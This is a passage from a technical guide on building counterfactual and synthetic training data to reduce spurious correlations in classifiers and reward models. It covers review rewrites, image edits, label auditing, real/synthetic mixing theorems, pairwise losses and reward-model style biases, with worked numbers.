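RATE measures what a model responds to. Reber and colleagues did not use it to build training data, but its double rewrites could help there. If 95% of romantic reviews are positive and each gets a rewritten partner with the opposite label, most of the positive reviews are originals and most of the negative ones are rewrites. Corrected spelling, a side effect of rewriting, would then predict "negative". Replacing each original with a version that has been rewritten twice would remove that clue, though the dataset would no longer contain the real reviews. Both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews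 cost about $60, or 0.24 cents per review, so the extra step is cheap.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

For a remembered fact, the simplest method is to replace the name in the article. For example, "Marta Ruiz became chief executive in May" becomes "Daniel Cho became chief executive in May." If the rest of the article stays the same, a later paragraph may still call the new executive "she" or mention Ruiz's previous job, so the builder has to change every reference to her. The builder should also replace a person with a person and a city with a city.

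Writing a new passage avoids such leftovers. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), a paper on training models to answer from supplied text, describes a pipeline that does this with GPT-4o. GPT-4o wrote a plausible wrong answer to each open question, and the pipeline reversed the answer to each true-or-false question. GPT-4o then wrote a Wikipedia-style passage of about 100 words that supported the wrong answer and did not mention the original one. For example, a question about which city hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics might get a passage that says Lisbon did.

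A fresh GPT-4o chat then read the question and passage, and chose which of the two answers the passage supported. The pipeline kept an item only if GPT-4o chose the new answer, and 97.9% of the open questions and 95.5% of the true-or-false questions passed. The final set had about 29,000 items, 24,000 of them open questions, and cost $77.83 to generate, or about 0.27 cents per item.

These pass rates probably overstate the quality of the items. The model that wrote the passages also judged them, so it could repeat its mistakes. The prompt always listed the original answer as A and the new one as B, so any tendency to choose B would raise the pass rate. The prompt also had no option for a passage that supported neither answer.

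A high pass rate also does not make a dataset good for training. Llama 2 models averaged 53.6% on eleven question-answering datasets after training on this set, and 59.2% after training on the original data. The researchers built the set to study the role of prior knowledge and trained on it without the real examples, so the result does not show how well training on pairs would work. A newly written passage also differs from the real one in much more than the answer, and these differences can become source artefacts.

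### Generated and edited images

Image generators can make the same kinds of edit, such as turning a red apple green. In *CF-VLM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) used SDXL to make such images for models that match pictures with captions. They paired each edited picture with the original caption and trained the model to score this pair lower than the original picture and caption. If the generator did change the colour, the builder knows that "a red apple" no longer fits. The main risk is that the generator also changes the lighting or the background.

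*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) presents Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which does not require the builder to know the cue in advance. The method edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes. A teacher, either a person or a program, then compares the original and edited images and decides whether the feature that determines the class has changed.

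Suppose that a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. The method edits a picture of a blond woman until the classifier predicts "not blond", and the result may be a picture of a blond man. Because the hair is still blond, the teacher keeps the original label. The two images form a label-preserving pair, which shows that the classifier was using gender as a cue. If the edit had changed the hair colour, the teacher would have given the image the new label. Bender and colleagues describe adding both kinds of image to the training data, but their algorithm listing adds only those that keep the original label.

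The method then retrains the classifier and repeats the process. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and cue, rose from 65.9% to 83.9% on a real set of 1,507 images of rat ovarian follicles. The correct class in these images depends on layers of cells, but follicle size gives the right class 82% of the time. On images of possible cancer tissue, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 78.7%, although a competing method reached 81.3%.

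In most of these experiments, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. Builders will rarely have such a network. A human teacher also improved the classifier, but the researchers compared types of teacher only on simple images of squares. The quality of the image editor also matters. On the squares, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 94.5% with the researchers' preferred editor but did not rise with two of the three alternatives.

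### Auditing a batch

All of these methods make mistakes, so the builder should estimate the error rate before training. A program can check whether each cue is present or absent as intended, and whether the real and counterfactual examples differ in average length. For images, Bender and colleagues used masks of the region containing the relevant feature to check whether an edit fell mostly inside it.

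A judge that understands the content should check the labels, and it should be a different model from the one that wrote the examples. It should read one text at a time without seeing the intended label, and be allowed to answer "unclear". If it has to choose between answers, their order should be random. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and two language models may well misread the same sentence.

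People should therefore check a random sample that includes both accepted and rejected examples. This measures the judge's own errors, which the builder can use to correct its estimate. Suppose that a judge flags 8% of a batch as mislabelled. The human check finds that it catches 80% of wrong labels but also flags 4% of correct ones. If e is the true error rate, then

0.80e + 0.04(1 − e) = 0.08

so e is about 5.3%. Discarding everything the judge flagged would leave an error rate of about 1.1%.

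A small sample gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. The human reviewer of UNMASK's inference edits found 5 failures in 50 accepted examples, which is consistent with a true rate of about 3% to 22%. Twenty failures in 400 examples would narrow the range to roughly 3% to 8%. The builder should sample each label and each type of edit separately, because errors that are rare overall may be common in one group.

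Mislabelling even 5% of the rewrites can undermine a balanced dataset. Suppose 2,000 real reviews contain "romantic", 1,900 positive and 100 negative. Each is paired with a rewrite that has the opposite label, but 5% of the rewrites fail to reverse the verdict. Then 95 of the 1,900 rewrites labelled negative still praise the film, and 5 of the 100 labelled positive still criticise it.

| What the review expresses | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Share with the wrong label |
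|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 1,995 | 95 | 4.5% |
| Criticism | 5 | 1,905 | 0.3% |

The dataset still has 2,000 positive and 2,000 negative labels, so counting them would not reveal a problem. But praise is now mislabeled far more often than criticism. If reviews without "romantic" are labeled correctly, the model can lower its loss by giving praise a slightly lower probability of "positive" whenever the word appears. The errors have created a weak association in the opposite direction, a form of overcorrection.

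Deleting the 100 failed rewrites does not fully fix this. It leaves 1,995 positive reviews and 1,905 negative ones, so "romantic" again predicts praise slightly, at 51.2%. The builder also has to either delete the real reviews paired with the failed rewrites, which leaves 1,900 of each, or rewrite those reviews again. The same applies to any filter that rejects only the generated half of a pair.

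Much higher error rates can ruin the model. When Bender and colleagues used a teacher that decided at random, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance.

### Coverage

Even if every label is correct, a model trained on pairs that all contain the word "romantic" may stop relying on that word but continue to rely on "love story". The examples should therefore vary how the cue is expressed, how strong it is and which topics it appears with. The table gives a plan for the film reviews.

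| What varies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Phrasing of the cue | "romantic"; "a love story"; "they fall for each other" |
| Topic | a period drama; a comedy; a war film |
| Strength of the cue | a passing mention; a full sentence; most of the review |

These options make 27 combinations, and 40 label-flipping pairs for each would come to 1,080 pairs. The verdicts should also vary from mild to emphatic, because a model trained only on extreme opinions may rely on the cue again when the opinion is harder to read. Some combinations will be implausible, and the builder should leave them out. It also helps to keep one or two phrasings out of the training data, to test later whether the effect extends to new wording.

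Zhang and colleagues made counterfactuals by editing objects, attributes and relations between objects, then tested the effect of leaving out each type of edit. Leaving out attribute edits lowered accuracy on attribute questions from 60.4% to 58.2%. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points on object questions when object edits were left out, and by 3.3 points on relation questions when relation edits were left out. Each drop was more than half of the full set's gain over ordinary fine-tuning, although some of the loss may have come from having fewer examples. Adding more counterfactuals of all three types helped less once there were 60% to 80% as many counterfactuals as real examples.

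Variety in the text around the cue also seems to help. Jin and colleagues warn that minimal edits can lack diversity and lead to overfitting, and CoBA shuffles and rebuilds texts to prevent this. They trained models on IMDb reviews and tested them on two other review collections, using a measure on which 50 is chance. CoBA scored 83.2 and 74.0, and AutoCAD, which makes smaller edits, scored 80.1 and 73.6. AugGPT, which varies the text without targeting any cue, scored 83.0 and 71.6. On the first collection, variety alone did about as well as variety combined with counterfactual edits.

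## Mixing real and synthetic examples

Adding correctly labelled counterfactual examples to real data can still teach a model a new shortcut. Generated text and images often contain artefacts that distinguish them from real examples, such as corrected spelling in a rewritten review. If most real examples with a cue have one label and most generated examples with that cue have the other, the model can learn a separate rule for each source. It then keeps its old association on real inputs, which are usually the only inputs it receives in use.

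### How balancing can create a new cue

Suppose a developer has 1,000 real photographs of birds, nearly all showing waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. A classifier trained on these could rely on the background. To correct this, the developer generates 900 synthetic images. The developer can add them all to the two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, or spread them evenly across all four groups.

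| Group | Real images | Added by filling | Added by spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 0 | 225 |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 450 | 225 |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 0 | 225 |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 450 | 225 |

Filling the small groups with synthetic images makes landbirds 50% of the water images, so the background alone no longer predicts the class. But landbirds are still only 5% of the real water images, while they are 100% of the synthetic ones. A classifier that can distinguish real images from synthetic ones could label every real bird on water a waterbird and every synthetic one a landbird. This rule correctly classifies 925 of the 950 water images in the training data but misclassifies every real landbird on water.

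Spreading the images makes landbirds 50% of the synthetic images with water backgrounds, but they are still 5% of the real ones and about 26% of the two combined. The background therefore remains a useful cue, even to a classifier that cannot distinguish real images from synthetic ones.

The next table gives the lowest average loss a classifier could reach without looking at the bird. At 0.69, the information is useless.

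| Training data | Using the background | Using the background and the source |
|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After filling the small groups | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| After spreading evenly | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Filling works perfectly if the model can't tell real examples from synthetic ones. If it can, filling makes the problem worse, because background and source together predict the class better than background alone did in the real data. In either case, spreading leaves the model some incentive to use the background, but much less than the real data did.

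### Why adding data cannot remove the problem

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023) prove in *From Fake to Real* that no choice of added synthetic images makes the class Y independent of the cue B and the source G (real or synthetic) together. The theorem applies when one class appears more often with cue b than with cue b′, and another class appears more often with b′ than with b. In that case, P(Y | B, G) differs from P(Y) for at least one combination of cue and source.

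A short proof uses only the four real counts. Let M be the number of real waterbirds on water and N the number on land. Let M′ be the number of real landbirds on water and N′ the number on land. The theorem's condition means that M > N and N′ > M′, so

M × N′ > N × M′

Now suppose that the class did not depend on the background and source together. The ratio of waterbirds to landbirds would then be the same for real water images as for real land images, which requires

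M × N′ = N × M′

The two statements cannot both be true. Neither includes synthetic images, so adding more of these images cannot help. In the bird example, the left side is 475 × 475 = 225,625 and the right side is 25 × 25 = 625.

The theorem doesn't estimate how large the harm is. It applies to a real dataset with a 51% to 49% imbalance as well as to one with 95% to 5%. It also doesn't show that any given model will use the source. A model can use the source only if it can detect it, and training will favour using it only if that is easier than recognising the bird.

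The theorem also applies only to adding data. Dropping 450 real images from each large group leaves 25 in every group, so the background no longer predicts the class. Counting each image in the small groups 19 times also removes this association. Both changes alter the proportions of real images across groups, which adding data cannot do.

### Training on one source at a time

Qraitem and colleagues' remedy, From Fake to Real, trains the model on a balanced synthetic dataset and then fine-tunes it on the real data. Each stage uses only one source, so training doesn't encourage the model to learn separate rules for real and synthetic data.

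The researchers tested this with ResNet-50, an image classifier, on three datasets. The classifier had to recognise smiling in CelebA-HQ, where the cue was gender, and gender in UTK-Face, where the cue was age. In SpuCo Animals, it had to distinguish large dogs, small dogs, landbirds and waterbirds, and the cue was the background. The researchers removed images so that between 90% and 99.9% of each class had its usual cue, with a minimum of 95% for SpuCo Animals. They generated the synthetic images from short prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead of editing real images, so the synthetic images were not paired with particular real ones.

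The table shows results on real SpuCo Animals images, averaged across bias levels. Every method that combined real and synthetic images used the same number of synthetic ones.

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Average over groups |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 30.6% | 68.1% |
| Synthetic only | 51.2% | 77.0% |
| Mixed, filling the small groups | 59.5% | 75.6% |
| Mixed, adding a balanced synthetic set | 48.9% | 76.8% |
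| Real, then synthetic | 59.6% | 82.8% |
| Synthetic, then real | 72.6% | 83.4% |

Reversing the order of the stages hardly changed average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by 13 points. On CelebA-HQ, worst-group accuracy was 82.3% after pretraining on balanced synthetic images and 69.6% after pretraining on synthetic images that copied the real imbalance. It was 58.9% without synthetic images, so some of the gain came from just having more images.

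These results show that separate stages worked better than mixing, but they are weaker evidence that source artefacts were the reason. Tests on synthetic images give some support for that explanation. When the researchers mixed in a balanced synthetic set, the worst group scored 28 points below the average on real images and 10 points below it on synthetic ones. A classifier that relied on the background mainly in real images would produce that pattern. With separate stages, the gaps were 11 and 7 points.

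In another experiment, they degraded the synthetic UTK-Face images with blur, noise and pixelation. This should make synthetic images easier to tell from real ones, and so harm mixing more than training in separate stages. Worst-group accuracy fell by about 7 points under both mixing schemes and by 5.6 points with separate stages. Results varied between runs by more than the difference between these drops, so the experiment neither confirms nor rules out the explanation.

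The models are also old, and newer image generators may leave traces that are harder to detect, although larger classifiers may be better at detecting them. Separate stages also outperformed mixing with a vision transformer, a different kind of network from ResNet-50, which reached 82.8% on CelebA-HQ with separate stages and at most 64.9% with mixing.

### Keeping the association from returning

The real data still contain the original correlation, so the second stage can teach the model the association again. For some runs, Qraitem and colleagues' search selected a learning rate of 10⁻⁹ for the real-data stage, which suggests that this was a problem, because the weights would barely move at that rate.

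Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2025) avoid this search in *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification* by freezing most of the network. They train on balanced synthetic images, then use the real images to retrain only the last layer, which predicts a class from the network's features. They report better results than From Fake to Real, even with an unmodified image generator. They also changed the loss function, so freezing may not account for the whole improvement.

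Balanced synthetic data can be hard to obtain. Basu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often put water behind the bird when they asked for a waterbird on land, so images meant to break the correlation repeated it. They therefore fine-tuned the generator on real images from each group and discarded the quarter of its output that scored lowest for matching the intended class and group. In their tests, the resulting classifiers did about as well as established methods that use no synthetic data, and better when 99.9% of the training images had the usual cue.

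In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) compared mixing with separate stages at a much larger scale. They trained classifiers to recognise COVID-19 in slices from chest CT scans, and generated 40,000 synthetic slices with equal numbers for every combination of sex, age group and diagnosis. The table gives the Matthews correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, for ten groups of patients defined by sex and age.

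| Training data | Average over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| 58,499 real slices | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 58,499 real and 40,000 synthetic, mixed | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 40,000 synthetic, then 585 real | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Mixing helped when real slices were plentiful. With only 500, adding the 40,000 synthetic slices made the classifier worse. The mixture needed about 20,000 real slices to match the average score of training on all the real data. Balanced pretraining again did better, by about 0.12, than pretraining that copied the real data's mix of patients.

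The method used more real data than the 585 real slices, because the researchers had already trained the image generator on 62,829 others. The balance by age is also doubtful, because a separate classifier assigned only about a third of the synthetic slices to the intended age group, compared with the fifth expected from guessing. The scores measure how well the main classifier performed for each group, which is related to its reliance on a cue but isn't a measure of it.

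### Tests on text

Tests on text are rarer and do not settle which order works best. In the test closest to paired training, Román Jaimes fine-tuned a classifier already trained on SNLI on 14,631 real examples and their rewritten partners. Its consistency on held-out pairs rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. He then added as many ordinary SNLI examples as there were examples in the pairs, drawing a new sample for each pass through the data. Consistency was again 81.0%, and accuracy on ordinary test data was 88.4%.

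Román Jaimes attributes the lost accuracy to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. The mix of labels may also have contributed. "Neutral" is the correct label for about a third of SNLI but only a sixth of the paired examples, so training on the pairs may have made the classifier choose it less often. The added examples raised its share to about a quarter. Giving the pairs the same label proportions as the real data can avoid this second problem without adding examples.

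Source artefacts may have inflated the consistency figure. In the real data, "nobody is" appeared only in contradictions, so pairs containing it were always labelled "contradiction" when the first sentence was original and "entailment" when it was rewritten. Filling the small groups of birds with synthetic examples creates the same pattern. A classifier that could recognise the rewrites would get all of these pairs right, including the test pairs, which came from the same pipeline. Testing on pairs written by people would show how much of the improvement is real.

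*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) examines whether synthetic examples strengthen a model's existing association. The researchers trained Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then on synthetic examples, and used HANS to test its reliance on words shared by the two sentences in each example. They concluded that synthetic data could reinforce this association but probably would not cause serious problems, and cautioned that other associations may behave differently. Because the synthetic examples were not counterfactuals, the results provide little evidence about whether real and counterfactual pairs would weaken the association.

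Other research on mixing ratios measures general performance. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) tested language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures containing up to 50% synthetic data. The larger models tolerated about twice the synthetic share for the same loss of quality. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), adding original web text to synthetic text gave better results than synthetic text alone for every prompt tested. These findings can help a builder avoid damaging a model's general abilities, but a ratio that preserves them may still leave the learned association in place.

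### Choosing how to combine the data

Separate stages make sense when the builder has enough synthetic examples to train on by themselves. They have a further advantage if the synthetic labels are slightly but consistently wrong. Li and Zou (2026), in *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, analyse a case where real and synthetic inputs look the same but their labels follow different rules. In one dimension, let the correct weight be w for real data and w + δ for synthetic data. If a share p of the training data is synthetic, the best fit to the mixture is

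(1 − p)·w + p·(w + δ) = w + p·δ

Adding more data in the same proportions will not remove the error p·δ, where p is the synthetic fraction of the mixture. This error adds a loss proportional to p²δ², so a mixture that is half synthetic has 25 times the added loss of one that is a tenth synthetic. Training on synthetic data first and real data second avoids the error because the second stage corrects the weight.

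That result depends on the real data teaching the right rule. The real bird photographs, however, are also the source of the unwanted association, so a second stage long enough to correct the errors from the synthetic data might restore the model's reliance on the background. The builder should measure this reliance during the second stage and, if it starts to rise, stop training or freeze more of the network.

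For text, the builder can instead rewrite both members of each pair, for example with RATE's double rewrites. A weaker trace of the rewriting can still distinguish them, because one member has been through the language model twice and the other only once. Rewriting both is also a poor choice if the generated text differs noticeably from what users will write.

A builder who wants to keep real text can pair equal numbers of real examples from each label. Suppose 1,900 real romantic reviews are positive and 100 are negative. Pairing 100 of each with label-flipping rewrites gives 400 reviews, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews among both the real and the synthetic ones, so whether a review is real or synthetic does not predict its label. This method discards 1,800 real reviews, and it can't be used for a cue like "nobody is" that appears with only one label.

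When real data are too scarce to discard, the builder can spread the synthetic examples over all the groups and reweight the real ones. In the bird example, each real image in a small group would count 19 times. Landbirds would then make up half the weight of the water images in both the real and the synthetic data. This works only if the synthetic images cover every group. Reweighting can't balance the synthetic images after filling, because none of them show waterbirds on water.

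Heavy weights make the result depend on very few images. A standard formula for the effective number of examples divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. For the real water images, this gives

(475 + 25 × 19)² / (475 + 25 × 19²) = 95

The 500 images provide about as much information as 95 equally weighted ones, and a wrong label in the small group does 19 times the damage. Qraitem and colleagues tried related methods that gave extra weight to combinations of cue and source that were rare or on which the model did poorly. For a mixture with a balanced synthetic set, these methods raised worst-group accuracy across the three datasets from 52.6% to as much as 69.0%. Training in separate stages reached 70.3% without reweighting.

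Weighting each source as a whole does not have the same effect. *Data Factory with Minimal Human Effort Using VLMs* (2025) fills each place in a training batch from the synthetic images with probability α and from the real ones otherwise. Lowering α limits the influence of flawed synthetic images, but landbirds remain 5% of the real water images at any α.

For images, the builder may also know which parts are synthetic. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the location of the target object, recorded when the image was made, as an extra training signal intended to make the model rely more on the object and less on the background or artefacts. This could help when a builder has to mix real and synthetic examples, but the target must occupy a definite region, which the opinion in a review usually does not.

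### Adding unrelated data

Counterfactual examples can also leave a trace in a model when they all cover one narrow subject. If every example is a film review, the model can lower its loss by treating any input as though it were about films. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such effects in 33 language models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as teaching the model false facts about baking cakes.

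They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference between the two models' internal activations on the first five tokens (words or word fragments). When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations, the model produced text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results and allowed five exchanges with the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without the results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 exchanges.

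The researchers suspected overfitting to what the training examples had in common. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that carried the trace with the original model's values. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models. Predictions on unrelated text improved in two of them, which suggests that the trace had been hurting predictions outside the narrow subject of the fine-tuning data.

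Adding unrelated web text to the fine-tuning data weakened the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 narrow examples and added 4,000 to 80,000 unrelated ones. Adding 4,000 already weakened the trace markedly, and with 40,000 the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the training. The extra text sometimes also made the model learn less of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. In Llama 3.2 1B, adding 4,000 unrelated examples reduced the trace to the original model's level, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

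None of these models was trained on counterfactual pairs, so the right amount of unrelated data for a paired dataset is unknown. A tenth is a reasonable starting point, and the builder can increase it if the model's behaviour on other subjects changes. But unrelated data won't correct an imbalance within the task. Adding news articles to a set of film reviews, for example, does not change the share of romantic reviews that are positive in either source. Ordinary examples of the same task, such as those Román Jaimes used, preserve accuracy on the task but also bring back some of the original correlation. Builders of reward models can add ordinary chat data for a similar purpose.

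### Checking for source artefacts

Before fine-tuning, the builder can train a separate classifier to check whether real and synthetic examples are distinguishable. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) used a similar test on images from generators trained on different datasets. A classifier identified the generator's training dataset for 77.6% of generated images, compared with 82.0% accuracy in identifying the source dataset of real images, so generated images can carry clear traces of the data their generator was trained on.

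The comparison should use real and synthetic examples with the same combination of class and cue. Otherwise, a classifier could separate the bird images after filling just because most of the synthetic ones show an unusual background. Both members of a pair should go into the same half of the data, training or test, so that the classifier can't recognise a test example from having trained on its partner. With equal numbers from each source, guessing would give 50%, and a test on 400 examples has a margin of error of about five points.

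A high score means the trace is available to the model, though the model may not use it. A score near 50% is reassuring only if the classifier is at least as capable as the model the builder plans to fine-tune. If the score is high, the builder should first remove easy differences such as file format, image size, text length and punctuation, then repeat the test.

After training, the builder should compare the model's reliance on the cue in real and synthetic test data. The synthetic test set must cover every group, including any with no training examples. One measure of this reliance is the model's accuracy on waterbirds against water minus its accuracy on waterbirds against land. The table shows what to expect, assuming the two kinds of image are otherwise equally difficult.

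| What the classifier learned | Difference on real images | Difference on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| To ignore the background | Near zero | Near zero |
| To rely on the background in all images | Positive | Positive |
| To use background and source, after filling | Positive | Negative |
| To use background and source, after spreading | Positive | Near zero |

Worst-group accuracy can't distinguish all of these cases, because it is low whether the difference is positive or negative. Testing only on synthetic images is riskier still, because after spreading, a classifier could pass that test while relying on the background in every real photograph.

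The most direct test of whether a classifier relies on an example's source, real or synthetic, is to change only the source. The builder passes real test examples through the generator that made the synthetic training examples, instructs it to keep the content, and checks that the class and background are unchanged. Each original and its copy form a label-preserving pair in which the source is the cue. If the classifier labels a real photo of a bird on water "waterbird" and the regenerated copy "landbird", it is responding to traces left by the generator.

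## Training on the pairs

The builder can train with a loss that treats the two members of a pair as unrelated examples or with one that compares them. Comparing them acts on the association more directly, but it can harm the model if the pairs are the wrong kind.

### Three objectives

The simplest option ignores the pairing and applies the ordinary loss to the mixed dataset:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

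N is the total number of real and counterfactual examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the model gives to that label. This loss works with both label-preserving and label-flipping pairs because each example has its own label. Training discourages the association only through the balance of the data.

The ordinary loss almost vanishes once both answers in a pair are right, so training does little to close any remaining gap between their probabilities. For example, if a model gives the correct label a probability of 95% on a real review and 99.9% on its label-preserving partner, the two losses add up to only about 0.05.

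The second objective adds a penalty on that gap. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* introduced it as counterfactual logit pairing:

L = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ · Σ |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the ordinary loss on a real example x with label y, and f(x) is the model's predicted probability. The logit g(x) is the logarithm of the odds, log(f(x) / (1 − f(x))). For each x, training draws one counterfactual x′ at random, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In the example above, the logits are 2.9 and 6.9, so with λ = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.4, eight times the ordinary loss. The penalty continues to reduce differences between the logits after both answers are correct, although some of those differences would never change an answer.

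The researchers wanted to fix a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. They trained on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, swapping identity terms at random, and left some terms out of training to test whether the effect spread to them. They report that the penalty reduced such gaps without harming overall performance.

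Applying the penalty to label-flipping pairs is a mistake, because their correct answers differ. Suppose that both members have labels and that the model gives them logits of g and −g. The loss for the pair is then

2 · log(1 + e^(−g)) + 2λg

For λ below 0.5, the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct label a probability of 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, training keeps that probability at 90% even on pairs the model could get right with certainty. When λ is 0.5 or above, the loss is lowest when the model gives both labels 50% and ignores the difference that should determine its answer.

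The same thing happens by accident when an edit is meant to preserve the label but changes it. Swapping identity terms in a toxic comment often does this, so the researchers also tried applying the penalty only to comments that raters had labelled non-toxic.

The third objective is for reward models. It uses a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ to the same prompt x:

L = −log σ(m), where m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

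R is the model's score, m is the margin between the two scores, and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)) converts m into the probability that the first answer is better. The Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ(m), is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the better answer leads by two points, and 1.31 when it trails by one. If two answers are equally good, the builder can label them a tie and use −½ · [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)], which is lowest when the scores are equal.

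| Objective | Label-preserving pairs | Label-flipping pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | Both members, with the same label | Both members, each with its own label |
| Ordinary loss plus penalty | Yes | Only without the penalty |
| Preference loss | Two equally good answers that differ in the cue, labelled a tie | A better and a worse answer that show the cue equally |

### Five style cues in reward models

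If a reward model gives padded answers higher scores, a chat model trained on those scores will learn to pad its answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five cues of this kind: length, structure (such as lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, they made 100 test pairs with RATE's double rewrites and took the majority of three human judgements on each pair.

The researchers compared these judgements with the choices of four open reward models, using two measures. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the cue in pair i, and 0 otherwise. Let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Then

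skew = (1/N) · Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) · Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is the share of pairs in which the model favours the cue, and it should match the rate at which people do. Miscalibration is the share of pairs on which the model and the human majority disagree. A model can match the human skew and still be badly miscalibrated. If people prefer the longer answer in 50 pairs out of 100 and the model prefers it in the other 50, both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

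The reward models' training data partly explained their errors. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer was structured, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. The models seem to have exaggerated such patterns. Across the test pairs, the cues correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices.

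To correct this, the researchers took comparisons in which neither answer showed the cue and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add it. The original chosen answer remained the better one. They fine-tuned on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue. For structure and jargon, a quarter of the 1,000 examples were ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chat models' answers, included to keep the training data from differing too much from normal use.

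Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average absolute difference between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The table shows the change for each cue in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
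| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Nearly all of the improvement in miscalibration came from vagueness and jargon. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. Before training, the models favoured structured answers about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Making the models favour these answers less therefore moved them away from the human rates.

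Both increases could be due to chance, because their intervals include zero. The intervals are probably too wide, though, because the calculation treats the results before and after training as independent samples when they come from the same test pairs. The fall in skew is itself some evidence of overcorrection, because miscalibration can't be smaller than the gap between the model's skew and the human skew. A model that starts at the human rate and drops ten points below it must disagree with people on at least 10% of pairs.

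This was predictable from the measurements taken before training. The models had no excess preference for structure or sycophancy to correct, so anyone building the pairs who had compared the two skews first would have left both cues out.

### Why one-sided pairs overshoot

In every rewritten pair, only the worse answer has the cue. The answers differ in both quality and style, so these pairs are neither label-preserving nor label-flipping. The pairs give the model no signal for when to stop lowering the score of an answer with the cue.

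For example, suppose a reward model scores an answer by its quality, plus a weight w if it contains the cue. The better answer's quality is higher by d. In the rewritten pairs, only the worse answer contains the cue, so the better answer's margin is d − w. The table shows the loss for d = 1.

| Weight on the cue, w | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 0 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.13 |
| −2 | 0.05 |

At a weight of zero, the model would not use the cue, but the loss keeps falling as the weight becomes negative, so training ends at zero only if the builder happens to stop it there.

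Adding the mirror image of each pair, in which the better answer has the cue and the worse one lacks it, solves this. The mirror pair's margin is d + w, so the combined loss, −log σ(d − w) − log σ(d + w), is lowest at w = 0. Ties between equally good answers that differ only in the cue have the same effect, because their margin is w and the tie loss is lowest when w is zero.

Mirror pairs need checking because adding the cue to the better answer may make it worse. Formatting a good answer as a list rarely harms it much, but a precise answer made vague may no longer be the better one.

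The builder can also train w towards a target above zero. Suppose people prefer the structured version of otherwise equal answers 65% of the time. If 65% of the training labels for such pairs favour structure, the loss is lowest at w = log(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62.

Ordinary comparisons can also supply some examples in which the better answer has the cue. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 250 such comparisons for structure, but the skew still fell below the human rate.

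### Adding ties

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds both label-flipping pairs and ties. In its method, Crome, a language model lists what makes an answer good, such as accuracy or relevance, then improves or worsens an answer on one of these qualities at a time. The builder doesn't have to know which cues the reward model relies on, because the edits target quality.

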